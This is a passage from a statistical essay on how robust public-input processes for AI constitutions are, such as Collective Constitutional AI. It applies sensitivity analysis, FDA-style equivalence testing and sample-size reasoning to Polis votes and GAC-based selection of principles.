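The average statement received 139 votes. If 90% of those voters agreed, the other 863 participants would have to agree at a rate of at least 84.2% to keep overall agreement at 85%. The statement would therefore fall below the 85% threshold if the people who never saw it were only six percentage points less favourable than those who did.

The table gives the tipping point for other cases.

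| Agreement among those who voted | 139 votes | 500 votes | 920 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 84.9% | 84.1% | 74.1% |
| 90% | 84.2% | 80.1% | 29.3% |
| 95% | 83.4% | 75.1% | Cannot fail |

With 139 votes, the tipping point stays near 84% whatever the voters thought, because the unseen votes outnumber the seen ones by six to one. With 920 votes, about as many as the most widely shown seed statements received, 90% agreement is nearly safe. Two statements with the same GAC can therefore differ greatly in robustness, which a ranking by GAC doesn't show.

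The organisers could partly test whether a gap of six points is plausible by comparing people who voted early on a statement with those who voted late, or people who stopped at 30 votes with those who continued. If these groups usually differed by one point, a gap of six would look unlikely. In a future process, the organisers could also test the size of the gap by reserving a few of each person's votes for statements drawn at random after submissions close. This would give an almost unbiased estimate of what the other participants think.

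The calculation treats the 1,002 participants as the whole population, so it ignores sampling error. It also assumes that both groups agree equally often and that the unseen votes differ by the same amount in each. If only one group's unseen votes differed, the agreement rate among them could fall to about 79%, 11 points below the rate for seen votes, before the GAC dropped below 0.723. A fuller analysis would vary the two groups separately, as the Alzheimer's trials did with their penalties.

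The calculation also omits the smoothing Polis applies to its estimates. If 63 of 70 voters in each group agree, the product is 0.81 without smoothing and 0.79 with it. An average statement therefore needs about 86% agreement among its voters, not 85%. The effect shrinks as votes accumulate. If all 1,002 people had voted, smoothing would move the tipping point only from 84.2% to 84.4%.

Treating the cut-off as fixed is a larger simplification, since Anthropic selected statements by rank. If unseen voters were six points less favourable to every statement, all the scores would fall but the ranking would hardly change. Under this rule, it matters whether unseen voters would favour some statements over others. "The AI should be kind" and "AI should be nice to the users" fell on either side of the cut-off, and the gap between them is roughly one percentage point of agreement in each group. Assuming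 each statement received an average number of votes, they would change places if unseen voters preferred the second by about a fifth of a point. The choice between them was essentially arbitrary, although it may not have mattered much, since they ask for similar things.

The same calculation applies to newer projects, such as the Collective Intelligence Project's framework for communities that want to shape their own models. The framework, described in *Community Models*, also uses Polis to collect votes and GAC to select principles.

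### When missing votes change the groups

The tipping-point calculation keeps the opinion groups fixed, but Polis might have grouped people differently with more votes. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, tested how robust GAC is to missing votes. They used records from two French elections in which thousands of voters had approved or disapproved of every candidate. They deleted some votes, recalculated the scores and compared the new ranking of candidates with the original.

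Randomly deleting votes made the GAC ranking noticeably worse once fewer than half remained. Deletions that imitated how Polis chooses statements produced a ranking that was negatively correlated with the true one when few votes remained. Across the Polis datasets in a public library of voting data, the median share of votes present was 15.5%, so Collective Constitutional AI, at 14%, is typical.

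The elections had only 16 and 12 candidates. A voter who keeps 15% of 12 votes has judged about two candidates. Polis leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes when it forms groups, and Blair and colleagues followed the same rule, so at that rate almost nobody can have been left to group. Even at 50%, the average voter in the smaller election had six votes, which may be why the problems began around there. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast more than 30 votes each on average. The experiment shows that GAC can break down when each person casts few votes, but it does not show that this happened at Anthropic. A more direct check would be to delete a random half of the project's own votes, many times, and count how often each principle survived.

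Blair and colleagues also proposed two scores that do not depend on a single division into groups, and both were much more robust to missing votes. With complete data from the 2007 election, the centrist François Bayrou came first on both new scores but 11th out of 12 on GAC, despite having the broadest support. Under the trial guideline, replacing GAC with another score would be a supplementary analysis because it changes the summary measure. Since no votes were missing, Bayrou's ranking is a reason to doubt that GAC was the right thing to estimate, not evidence that it was estimated badly.

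### Does a new menu ask a new question?

Morris, Kahan and White (2014), in *Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials*, offer three tests for a proposed sensitivity analysis. It must address the same question as the main analysis, it must be able to reach a different conclusion, and if it does, there must be real doubt about which analysis to believe.

Having a second team moderate the same submissions under the same written criteria would pass all three tests. Replacing each missing vote with the average of the observed votes and recalculating agreement would fail the second test, because it repeats the original assumption and so can only give the same answer. Restoring plainly nonsensical submissions would fail the third, because nobody would prefer the result.

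The main objection to using sensitivity analysis here is that a new option set may fail the first test. Morris and colleagues give the example of a trial that invited some of its 67,800 men to a scan for a dangerous swelling of the main abdominal artery. A fifth of those invited did not accept. The effect of being invited and the effect of the scan on men who would follow the plan are different quantities, so a difference between them should not reduce confidence in either. Likewise, if organisers start a second process with different seed statements, participants vote on different things. The second constitution might then differ from the first and still be correct, because the process addressed a different question.

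The objection is right for some menus. Polis participants say whether they agree with each statement on its own. A menu that made them choose between honesty and kindness would measure their priorities, so there is no reason to expect it to produce the same list.

If developers could always raise this objection, though, they could dismiss any unwelcome rerun. The objection also fits badly with what developers want to claim. Huang and colleagues aimed for a model whose behaviour is consistent with "a public's preferences for its behavior", which is broader than that public's preferences among 275 particular statements. Since the estimand should follow from the objective, theirs should extend beyond one set of statements.

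A public input exercise can define its estimand over a class of acceptable option sets. The FDA allows something similar in clinical trials, where a company can define a treatment as a new drug added to a background therapy "dosed as required". A change in the background dose is then part of the treatment and does not need separate handling. Morris and colleagues similarly accept different definitions of an unclear outcome, such as when a fever has ended, as ways of asking the same question.

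For a public constitution, let $\mathcal{M}$ be the collection of menus that the organisers' written rules allow, with a probability for each. The estimand for an idea $i$ could be

$$\pi_i=P_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\big(i\text{ enters the constitution}\big)$$

or the probability that the idea would be included if the organisers drew an acceptable menu at random. Each run is then one draw, and differences between menus count as uncertainty about a single answer.

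The drawback is that somebody has to define the class, and the definition can determine the result. Almost everything may look stable if the class contains only the original seeds in a different order, while very little may survive if it contains any 21 seeds that any organisation might write. The organisers also need a rule for recognising the same idea in different words, which requires the same kinds of judgments as merging statements. An average can also describe a result that never occurs. An idea with $\pi_i=0.5$ is in some constitutions and missing from others, and the developer still has to decide whether to train on it.

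The new scores from Blair and colleagues make part of this easier because they satisfy a condition called election additivity: if the same people vote on two menus, a statement's score on the combined menu is the average of its two separate scores, weighted by the number of statements in each menu. A statement that scores 0.6 against a menu of 100 statements and 0.9 against a menu of 50 scores 0.7 against all 150. Organisers can therefore see exactly how much each part of the menu contributes. But the score still depends on the menu, so someone who adds 50 statements on one topic gives that topic more weight. Blair and colleagues assume the statements are a meaningful guide to how opinion divides.

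A developer could follow the Alzheimer's trials and report two estimands. The first would describe support for the statements that people actually saw, and the tipping-point analysis above would be a sensitivity analysis for it. The second would describe which ideas would be included across acceptable menus, which is closer to what a developer needs to know before training a model on "the public's" principles. Collective Constitutional AI provides much evidence about the first but very little about the second, because it used one menu. An idea included under that menu could have a true inclusion probability of 95% or only 20%, and reanalyzing the same votes cannot show which. Under the FDA's rule about assumptions that nobody can adequately investigate, a claim about the wider class of menus might not be acceptable for decisions until someone has run the process with other menus.

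## Equivalence: how large a difference still counts as the same result

If a developer repeats its public-input process with new participants or a different summariser, the two results will differ at least slightly, because chance alone changes vote counts. The developer therefore needs a rule for when the results are close enough to count as the same. One obvious rule is to run an ordinary significance test and call the results the same if the difference is not significant.

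The lack of a significant difference between two runs does not show that their results are the same, because a test can miss a large difference when there are few votes. If 18 of 20 people agree with a statement in one run and 14 of 20 in the other, support has fallen from 90% to 70%, yet the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. A developer who treated every non-significant difference as no difference could make almost any result look stable by recruiting fewer people. This mistake is common even among trained researchers. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, examined 279 claims of no effect in the abstracts of leading economics journals and found that nearly 73% were stated flatly, with no mention of statistical significance, the size of the estimate or a lack of evidence.

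To show that a generic drug reached the bloodstream as well as the original, manufacturers used to test for a difference, find none, and then argue that the study had enough power to detect one. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size, and by convention they needed an estimated 80%. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed that this method can count two products as equivalent in one trial but not in a more precise trial that finds the same difference. Suppose a difference of 20 units would matter, and a small trial finds a difference of 10 with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 6. The products count as equivalent. If a more careful trial finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, they don't, because the trial is now precise enough to establish that the difference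 is not zero. In large studies, the method's rate of false equivalence could also approach 20%, though many of its users believed it was 5%.

### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann, who worked at the FDA, favoured a procedure that starts from the opposite assumption. The analyst presumes that the results differ by an important amount and looks for evidence that they do not. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the support that a statement would have in each run with an unlimited number of voters, and let $\Delta$ be the equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as no meaningful difference. The hypotheses are

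$$H_0:\; p_1-p_2\le-\Delta\ \text{ or }\ p_1-p_2\ge\Delta,\qquad H_1:\; -\Delta<p_1-p_2<\Delta$$

The results can differ in either direction, so the analyst runs a separate test for each. One tries to rule out that support was lower by $\Delta$ or more in the first run, and the other that it was higher by $\Delta$ or more. If $d$ is the observed difference and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of votes, the analyst declares equivalence only if both of these hold:

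$$\frac{d+\Delta}{SE}\ge1.645,\qquad \frac{\Delta-d}{SE}\ge1.645,\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{\hat p_2(1-\hat p_2)}{n_2}}$$

The value 1.645 gives each test an error rate of about 5%. Schuirmann worked with blood measurements and used a slightly different distribution, but the same logic applies to votes.

In the confidence-interval form of the procedure, which is easier to remember, the analyst calculates the 90% interval for the difference and declares equivalence if all of it lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at its own end. If part of the interval falls outside the margin, the data cannot rule out an important difference, but this does not show that the results differ. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends calling the result "inconclusive"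 when the data can exclude neither a difference of zero nor one as large as the margin.

### One statement in two runs

In an invented example, 88% of 139 voters agree with a statement in one run, and 85% of another 139 agree in a second run (139 is the average number of votes per statement in Collective Constitutional AI). The observed difference is 3 points with a standard error of 4.1, so the 90% interval runs from about −3.7 to 9.7 points. That interval fits within a margin of 10 points, so the runs are equivalent by that standard. With a margin of 5 points, they can't be called equivalent, because true support could easily have been 8 or 9 points higher in the first run. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference (p ≈ 0.46), whatever margin the developer chooses.

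No statement with about this much support could pass at 5 points with so few votes. Even if both runs came out at exactly 88%, the interval would extend 6.4 points in each direction. The failure at 5 points is therefore a reason to collect more votes, not a reason to think the statement is unstable.

If each run had 2,000 votes and the percentages stayed the same, the interval would be 1.2 to 4.8 points. The runs would then be significantly different and also equivalent at a margin of 5 points. Both conclusions would be right, because support would have changed, but by less than the margin.

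Everything depends on the choice between 5 and 10, and the arithmetic gives no help with it.

### How generic drugs got their margin

The FDA has used a fixed margin for generic drugs for more than 30 years. The maker of a generic has to show that it is bioequivalent to the original drug, which means that people absorb the two at much the same rate and to much the same extent. The maker does not have to repeat the trials that showed the original works. The US statute, quoted in the FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), requires that absorption not show a "significant difference". Reading that phrase as a statistical term would bring back the faulty rule, so it matters how the FDA applies it.

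In a typical study, healthy volunteers take the original drug and the copy on separate occasions, and researchers measure the peak concentration in the blood and the total exposure over time. In 1991, an advisory committee recommended comparing the products by the ratio of their averages rather than the difference. The next year, the FDA recommended the two one-sided tests, with a 90% interval for the ratio that should usually fall between 80% and 125%. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) kept that approach. The limits are symmetrical as ratios because if the copy delivers 80% as much drug as the original, the original delivers 125% as much as the copy.

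Because the whole interval has to fit within the margin, a study can fail to establish equivalence even when its best estimate is close to 100%. Campbell and Gustafson (2020), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, quote a European advisory committee's example of a study with an interval from 75% to 120%. Its best estimate is about 95%, but it does not establish equivalence.

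These limits have less evidence behind them than their long use suggests. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), the draft of the current guidance, attributes them to "a clinical judgment" that products outside the range should not reach the market, in a footnote that cites no study. The FDA also applies the same range to many different drugs, although a given change in exposure is unlikely to matter equally for all of them. The range is probably best understood as a convention that started from expert judgement, not as an estimate of where harm begins.

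The FDA departs from the usual limits for drugs they plainly don't suit. For drugs whose blood levels vary by 30% or more within the same person, companies can widen the limits in line with that variation. For drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, where a small change in exposure can cause serious harm, RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that the 2022 draft required studies to meet the usual limits and also pass a test scaled to the original drug's variability.

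The FDA issued the final guidance in May 2026 to replace the 2001 version. Its notice (FDA, 2026) says the new text clarifies estimands, intercurrent events, sample size and outliers, and brings together the methods for highly variable and narrow-index drugs. The notice lists no new general limit. The guidance is nonbinding, like the FDA's text on estimands, but companies must submit every bioequivalence study they have conducted on the same formulation, including failed ones, and the FDA asks them to explain the failures. A comparable rule for public input would stop a developer from running a process four times and publishing only the two runs that agreed.

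### Grounds for choosing a margin

A developer could adopt another field's convention for how large a difference still counts as the same result. Fitzgerald did this to test economists' claims of no effect, using the psychologist Jacob Cohen's benchmarks for a small effect, such as 0.2 standard deviations. He reproduced 876 estimates behind 135 claims in five leading journals. Between 36% and 63% of the estimates failed the test, depending on the benchmark and how he counted, even though the margins were wider than many of the effects economists publish. A failure does not mean that the effect exists, and about a third of the estimates had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The 62 researchers he surveyed would typically have accepted a failure rate of 11% to 13% but predicted 35% to 38%, so they already suspected that the literature fell short of their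 own standards.

Borrowed conventions, such as 0.2 standard deviations, help expose weak claims because nobody chose them to suit the result. They are much less useful for deciding how large a difference matters. For a vote, 0.2 standard deviations is 10 percentage points when support is at 50% and 6.5 points when it is at 88%, and there is no particular reason to think that either is the smallest shift in public opinion that should change a model.

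The margin can instead be the smallest difference that would matter to somebody. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes several ways to find it, including cost-benefit calculations and asking people. If people would pay about $40 to avoid a day of eye irritation, a treatment that costs $20 a year has to prevent at least half a day of irritation a year to be worth its price. In another example, researchers measured participants' moods on a five-point scale twice, several days apart, and asked whether their mood had changed. The scores of those who reported a little change had moved by an average of 0.26 points for positive feelings and 0.28 for negative ones, so about 0.3 is a defensible margin for that scale. A developer could similarly train models on constitutions that differ by known amounts, then ask people whether they care about the differences in the responses.

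The chapter also describes the "small telescopes" approach, which suits replications of studies that never specified a margin. It sets the margin at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. This would be a poor choice for public input because a smaller first run would produce a wider margin. Cutting the number of votes to a quarter would roughly double the margin.

Fitzgerald recommends independent surveys, run before the analysis, that ask experts or stakeholders for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. Setting the margin from their combined answers makes it harder for a researcher to pick a convenient figure. Schuirmann likewise held that specialists in medicine and drug development should set the limits, not the statistician. It is less clear who the specialists are for a public constitution, and who should choose the margin is partly a political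 question.

#### Noise as a yardstick

The FDA's 2001 guidance contains another idea, which it used for a stricter kind of bioequivalence. Two doses of the same product don't produce identical blood levels in the same person, so the guidance compares the difference between the products, $T$ and $R$, with the difference between two doses of the original, $R$ and $R'$:

$$\text{difference ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{E(T-R)^2}{E(R-R')^2}}$$

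A ratio of 1 means that switching products changes the result no more than taking the original again. The guidance based its standard on a maximum ratio of 1.25.

The same calculation also works for a change of grader model. In the experiments by Clifford and colleagues, two models that applied the same principles disagreed on about 27% of choices, and one model disagreed with itself on about 19%. For a choice between two responses, the squared difference is 1 if the graders disagree and 0 if they agree, so the ratio is $\sqrt{0.27/0.19}$, or about 1.19. This would just meet the FDA's old standard, at least before allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

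This method risks setting too loose a limit when the original grader is inconsistent. If a grader disagreed with itself 40% of the time, a replacement could disagree with it 62% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, and still meet the limit. The FDA guarded against this by also requiring the ratio of the averages to fall between 80% and 125%, and a developer would need a similar fixed limit. By 2022, the FDA no longer used this stricter kind of bioequivalence in regulation, although it kept scaling for the special classes of drugs.

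#### Reporting a bound instead

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that the search for the right margin is often misguided. In many applications there is no point at which a difference suddenly starts to matter, and in that case, as Koobs and Koning put it in a shorter article, "no expert or convention can make one appear". They propose that analysts report how large the difference could be. Formally, they report a bound $\widehat\Delta_\alpha$ that satisfies

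$$\Pr(\mu<\widehat\Delta_\alpha)\ge1-\alpha$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the true difference and $\alpha$ is the error rate. In the two-run example, the bound at a 5% error rate is 9.7 points. Readers who would tolerate 10 points and readers who would tolerate only 5 can both use that figure, whereas the statement "equivalent at 10 points" is useful only to the first group.

The bound holds for an error rate fixed in advance. To let people choose the rate after seeing the results, Koobs and Koning use e-values, which measure the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, an e-value averages at most 1, so a value of 20 or more has at most a 5% chance of occurring. For every possible margin, the analyst computes an e-value against the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large, and plots the e-values as a curve. Readers can choose a point on the curve after seeing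 it. The guarantee then holds on average, meaning that the true probability of error divided by the error rate the reader chose has an expected value of at most 1.

E-values are also easy to combine, which would help with public input. Suppose one comparison gives an e-value of 8 against the hypothesis that the difference is 5 points or more, and another gives an e-value of 5. If the comparisons are independent, the analyst can multiply the e-values to get 40, which is enough to reject that hypothesis at an error rate of 2.5%. Otherwise, the analyst can only average them, which gives 6.5 and an error rate of about 15%. Comparisons that share a run are not independent, and neither are two ways of curating the same votes.

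A developer would still have to decide whether to train on a result that might be 9.7 points off. Koobs and Koning accept that a test at one fixed margin is appropriate when the consequences change only at that margin. Public-input processes often have such a cutoff, because a statement either enters the constitution or stays out.

### Margins chosen after the votes are in

Campbell and Gustafson show that an analyst who picks a margin to fit the data can always declare equivalence. If the 90% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, a margin of 0.51 yields equivalence, and a large enough margin will do so for any interval. In their simulations, the rate of false equivalence rose with the correlation between the margin and the data, and it stayed at its intended level when the two were independent.

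A margin's independence therefore matters more than its timing, and two FDA decisions support this. The makers of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, had not specified a margin for showing that it was no worse than another treatment. The FDA still accepted that it was no worse, because its reviewer could apply the standard margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points on a measure of long-term blood sugar, and the upper bound of the difference was 0.3. By contrast, two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met a margin set in advance by their designers, a difference of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and similar events. An FDA advisory committee judged that margin too generous, and the FDA refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of concerns about liver damage. AI developers cannot yet do what the insulin reviewer did, because there is no standard margin for public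 input.

The European committee would let analysts narrow a margin after seeing the results, but not widen it. If the plan specified 80% to 125% and the study's interval runs from 90% to 115%, the study may claim equivalence within the narrower range. Campbell and Gustafson worry that this would encourage researchers to start with the widest margin likely to be accepted and shrink it later. They also cite an argument that a claim at the narrowest possible margin would have only about an even chance of succeeding again in an identical second study.

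Koobs and Koning reply that a bound doesn't need to be valid as a hypothesis test, because it is a different kind of claim with its own guarantee. The two sides disagree less than it seems. A developer can truthfully report that two runs differed by less than 9.7 points, with 95% confidence. If it then adopts a margin of 10 points and announces that the runs gave the same result, it adds no evidence and makes the finding sound stronger than it is.

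### Votes, principles or behaviour

A margin on vote shares is the simplest to apply, because the statistics are standard and the developer can run the test before training. But the same statement has to appear in both runs, which rules out most comparisons between different menus. The developer also has to choose a scale, as the FDA did when it moved from differences to ratios. A fall from 55% to 50% and a fall from 95% to 90% are both 5 points, but the second doubles the share of people who do not agree. GAC enlarges differences further. If agreement in each of two groups falls from 90% to 85%, the GAC falls by almost 9 points, from 0.81 to 0.72.

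Small changes in votes can also determine whether a principle is included. Suppose the voters in the two-run example split into two equal groups that agree with the statement at the same rate. After Polis's smoothing, the statement's GAC is about 0.76 in the first run and 0.71 in the second. With Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723, the statement would enter the first run's constitution but not the second's, even though the runs are equivalent within a 10-point margin.

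This is the main argument for putting the margin on the selected principles. One such margin would require 90% of them to reappear in a second run. That figure should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random selections of 95 ideas from the same list of 275 would share about 33, or 35%. However, an overlap measure counts every change equally. Replacing "The AI should be kind" with "AI should be nice to the users" lowers the overlap as much as losing a principle about dangerous requests. Treating statements close to the cut-off as ties would remove many of the trivial changes, and a separate check of the most consequential principles would catch the serious ones.

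In principle, behaviour is the best measure of equivalence because it is what users experience. A developer could count two models as equivalent if people comparing their responses prefer each model between 45% and 55% of the time. Anthropic's two models might have met that standard on harmlessness, where the better one won about 53% of comparisons, yet they gave opposite kinds of answer about the moon landing.

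Average bioequivalence can also hide differences between individuals. The FDA's 2001 guidance estimates that two products with identical averages could still give about 10% of people a personal ratio outside 80% to 125%, if individuals differed moderately in how they responded to the switch. Testing prompts grouped by principle would reveal more than a single overall score would. Two models could also pass a behavioural test because training on a constitution has hardly any effect, in which case any two constitutions would produce equivalent models. The developer would therefore also need to show that a deliberately different constitution produces a detectable difference on the test.

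For a constitution, the main margin is probably most useful when applied to the selected principles, because they determine what the training aims at and a developer can check them before paying for it. Vote shares then help explain why a principle dropped out, and a behavioural test can show whether the change mattered.

### When every principle has to pass

A developer that tests each principle separately has to decide how to combine the results. Analysts who run many tests usually make each one stricter, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that the two one-sided tests need no such correction, because both have to succeed.

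The same reasoning applies to a whole constitution. Suppose the developer accepts a list of 75 principles only if all 75 pass. If one of them truly differs by the margin or more, the developer can accept the list only if that principle wrongly passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. This holds for any number of principles and any correlation between their results.

The drawback is that good lists can fail. The table shows how often a list would pass if all 75 principles were truly stable and their tests were independent.

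| Chance that each stable principle passes | Chance that all 75 pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.04% |
| 95% | 2% |
| 99% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 93% |

In practice, the same people vote on many of the statements, so the tests are not independent and the figures would differ somewhat. But a power of 90%, which is good for a single test, is far too low for a rule like this. The rule also favours short lists and lists of principles too vague for anyone to dispute.

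A less strict rule might accept the list if at least 68 of the 75 principles pass, or about 90%. If each test has 90% power, a fully stable list would pass about half the time. But testing each principle at a 5% error rate would no longer keep the risk of wrongly accepting the list at or below 5%. Suppose 67 principles are stable and almost certain to pass, while the other eight differ by exactly the margin. The list should fail, but it will pass if any one of the eight passes, and with independent tests the chance of that is 34%. Testing each principle at an error rate of about 0.6% would bring that chance back to 5%, but the developer would need more votes to keep the same power.

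The developer could also judge each principle on its own and keep those that pass. If 20 of the 75 differ by exactly the margin, on average one of them will pass by mistake, and there is a 64% chance that at least one will. That may be tolerable if the developer claims only that each principle passed a test with a 5% error rate. To claim that every principle in the final list is stable, it would need stricter individual tests.

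## Precision: how many participants and how many repeated runs

If a different thousand people from the same population took part in a public-input process, their votes would differ a little. This sampling error shrinks as more people take part. A different set of statements, written just as carefully under the same rules, might also produce different levels of support for the same ideas. Recruiting more people to judge the original statements does not reduce this design error.

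### Sampling error in Collective Constitutional AI

Take a statement in Collective Constitutional AI with the average 139 votes. If its voters divide equally between opinion groups A and B, and 85% of each group agrees, the GAC is 0.72, almost exactly Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723. The standard error of the GAC is approximately

$$SE(\text{GAC})\approx\sqrt{p_B^2\,\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A}+p_A^2\,\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n_B}}$$

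where $p$ is the share of each group that agrees and $n$ is its number of voters. With about 70 voters in each group, the standard error is 0.05, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.82. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the formula takes the opinion groups as given and Polis works them out from the same votes.

Huang and colleagues report a median score of 0.70, less than half a standard error below the cut-off. The table shows how often a statement would score above 0.723 if the organisers repeated the vote many times with new people and 139 votes each time.

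| Statement's average score | Chance of scoring above 0.723 |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1% |
| 0.65 | 8% |
| 0.70 | 32% |
| 0.75 | 72% |
| 0.80 | 96% |

Sampling error was unlikely to exclude a principle that scored 0.90, but whether a principle near the cut-off was included depended heavily on who took part. "The AI should be kind" scored about 0.02 higher than "AI should be nice to the users". If each statement had an average number of votes, the standard error of that gap is about 0.07.

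Anthropic selected statements by rank, which protects against a sample that happens to agree more with every statement. But chance can also raise agreement with some statements more than others, and that changes the ranking.

Distinguishing a score of 0.75 from the cut-off with 95% confidence would take about 1,800 votes per statement. Collecting that many for every statement would take about 13,000 participants, if each voted as often as the original participants did. It would be more efficient to stop showing statements that are clearly above or below the cut-off and collect the remaining votes on those near it.

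### Sample sizes for an equivalence test

An equivalence test, which has to rule out a difference as large as the margin, needs more votes than most projects collect. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a set of online tools for planning clinical trials, gives a formula for comparing two percentages. In the notation used for votes, each run needs

$$n=\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,\big(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2}\big)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

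votes on a statement. Here $p$ is the true support, the same in both runs, and $\Delta$ is the margin. The error rate is $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the chance of failing to establish equivalence when the runs really are the same. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\beta$ at 20%, they are 1.645 and 1.282.

For 85% support and a margin of 10 points, the answer is 219. UC Davis Health's *Equivalence Test* gives that figure for a drug trial with the same numbers. The last column of the table assumes 275 statements and 38 votes per person, as in Collective Constitutional AI.

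| Margin | Votes per statement in each run | Participants in each run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 219 | 1,600 |
| 5 points | 874 | 6,300 |
| 2 points | 5,460 | 39,300 |

Halving the equivalence margin quadruples the number of votes needed. Even with a margin of 10 percentage points, two runs the size of Collective Constitutional AI would have only about a 50% chance of establishing equivalence for a typical statement with 85% support.

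These figures assume that true support is identical in the two runs. Penn State's course notes page *Sample Size and Power* calls this assumption optimistic. If true support is 86% in one run and 84% in the other, a 5-point margin leaves only 3 points to spare, and each run needs about 1,750 votes per statement instead of 874. If the true difference is as large as the margin, no number of votes will give the test a good chance of passing.

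The sample size needed also depends on how the margin is expressed. In *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning*, Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) calculated how many patients are needed to show that a medical AI model works equally well for two groups. They set the margin as a ratio, from 0.80 to 1.25. When the model catches 75% of cases, comparing the rates of caught cases takes about 1,200 patients, but comparing the rates of missed cases takes about 11,100. The rate of missed cases is lower, so the same change in percentage points produces a larger ratio. For a statement with 85% support, a ratio margin on the people who do not agree would need about 32 times as many votes as the same margin on the people who do.

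### Why more participants cannot fix the menu

Experimental psychologists face the same problem with the words and pictures they show to participants. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people remember the names of animals better than the names of tools, and picks 20 of each. If the chosen animal names happen to be more memorable words, every participant will do better on them. Testing more people measures this chance difference more precisely, which makes it easier to mistake for a general difference between animal and tool names.

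*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) warns that if an analysis ignores this variation, its false positive rate rises as participants are added, up to 100%. The remedy is to treat the stimuli as a sample too. They need not be drawn at random from all possible stimuli, as long as the researcher could have chosen others. Anthropic could clearly have chosen seed statements other than the 21 it used.

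A fixed set of stimuli also limits what a study can detect. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* shows that when everyone responds to the same stimuli, power typically levels off below 100% no matter how many people take part, and the maximum can be low. According to *Power contours* (2019), that maximum depends on how many stimuli there are and how much they vary.

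The same ceiling applies to two runs with different menus. In an invented example, true support for an idea varies from menu to menu with a standard deviation of 6 points. The difference between two randomly drawn menus then has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points and is smaller than 5 points only 44% of the time. With a 5-point margin, the two runs would fail to show equivalence more than half the time, even if the whole country voted in both.

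### Dividing people among several menus

If organisers use $m$ option sets and $n$ different people judge each one, the variance of the average support for an idea is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_p^2}{mn}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the spread of true support between menus and $\sigma_p$ is the spread between individual votes. For a yes-or-no vote with 85% support, $\sigma_p$ is $\sqrt{0.85\times0.15}$, or about 36 points. The number of people appears only in the second term, so only more menus can reduce the first.

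The next table uses the invented 6-point spread.

| Menus | People per menu | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.1 points | Cannot be estimated |
| 1 | 10,000 | 6.0 points | Cannot be estimated |
| 4 | 250 | 3.2 points | ±10 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.2 points | ±5 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1.8 points | ±4 points |

Recruiting ten times as many people for one menu barely changes the error, while dividing the original 1,000 among four menus almost halves it. Organisers who use only one menu also cannot detect this error in their data. They would publish the usual margin of error for 1,000 people, about 2 points, when the real uncertainty was about 12.

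The last column is wider than twice the standard error because organisers have to estimate the spread between menus from the menus themselves. Four results give a poor estimate. If their standard deviation were 6 points, the true figure could plausibly be anything from about 3 to 22. Four menus are enough to reveal a serious problem, but a usefully narrow interval requires about ten.

The table's figures also depend on everyone voting on the idea. With only 139 votes in total, the error would be 6.7 points for one menu and 4.3 for four. With four menus, sampling error would account for half of the variance.

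Writing and moderating a menu costs money, so the best number of menus depends on the budget. *Power contours* describes a web tool that finds the cheapest combination of participants and trials for an experiment, and organisers can do the same with menus. If a menu costs $C_m$ and a participant costs $C_p$, the most efficient number of people per menu is

$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{C_m}{C_p}\cdot\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_m^2}}$$

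If a menu costs as much as 100 participants, the most efficient group size is about 60 people per menu. Six menus with 67 people each would cost about the same as one menu with 900 people, and would cut the error from 6.1 points to 3.0. Such small groups suit fixed menus better than Polis, which needs enough people to write statements and form opinion groups.

### How large the design error might be

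No public-input project has measured the spread between menus directly, but social scientists have measured something similar. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition makes people behave less morally. Huber and colleagues randomly selected 50 of the 95 teams that submitted a design, and 45 of those delivered a working experiment. Huber and colleagues then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the 45 designs, about 400 to each.

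On average, competition had a small negative effect. Four designs produced clear evidence of a negative effect, but one produced equally clear evidence of a positive effect. A team that ran only that design could have reported the opposite conclusion in good faith. After Huber and colleagues standardised the analysis, the true effects still varied between designs by 0.17 standard deviations, 57% more than the typical sampling error of a single design. Other teams' ratings of a design's quality explained almost none of this variation, although the evidence for variation was weaker among the higher-rated half of the designs.

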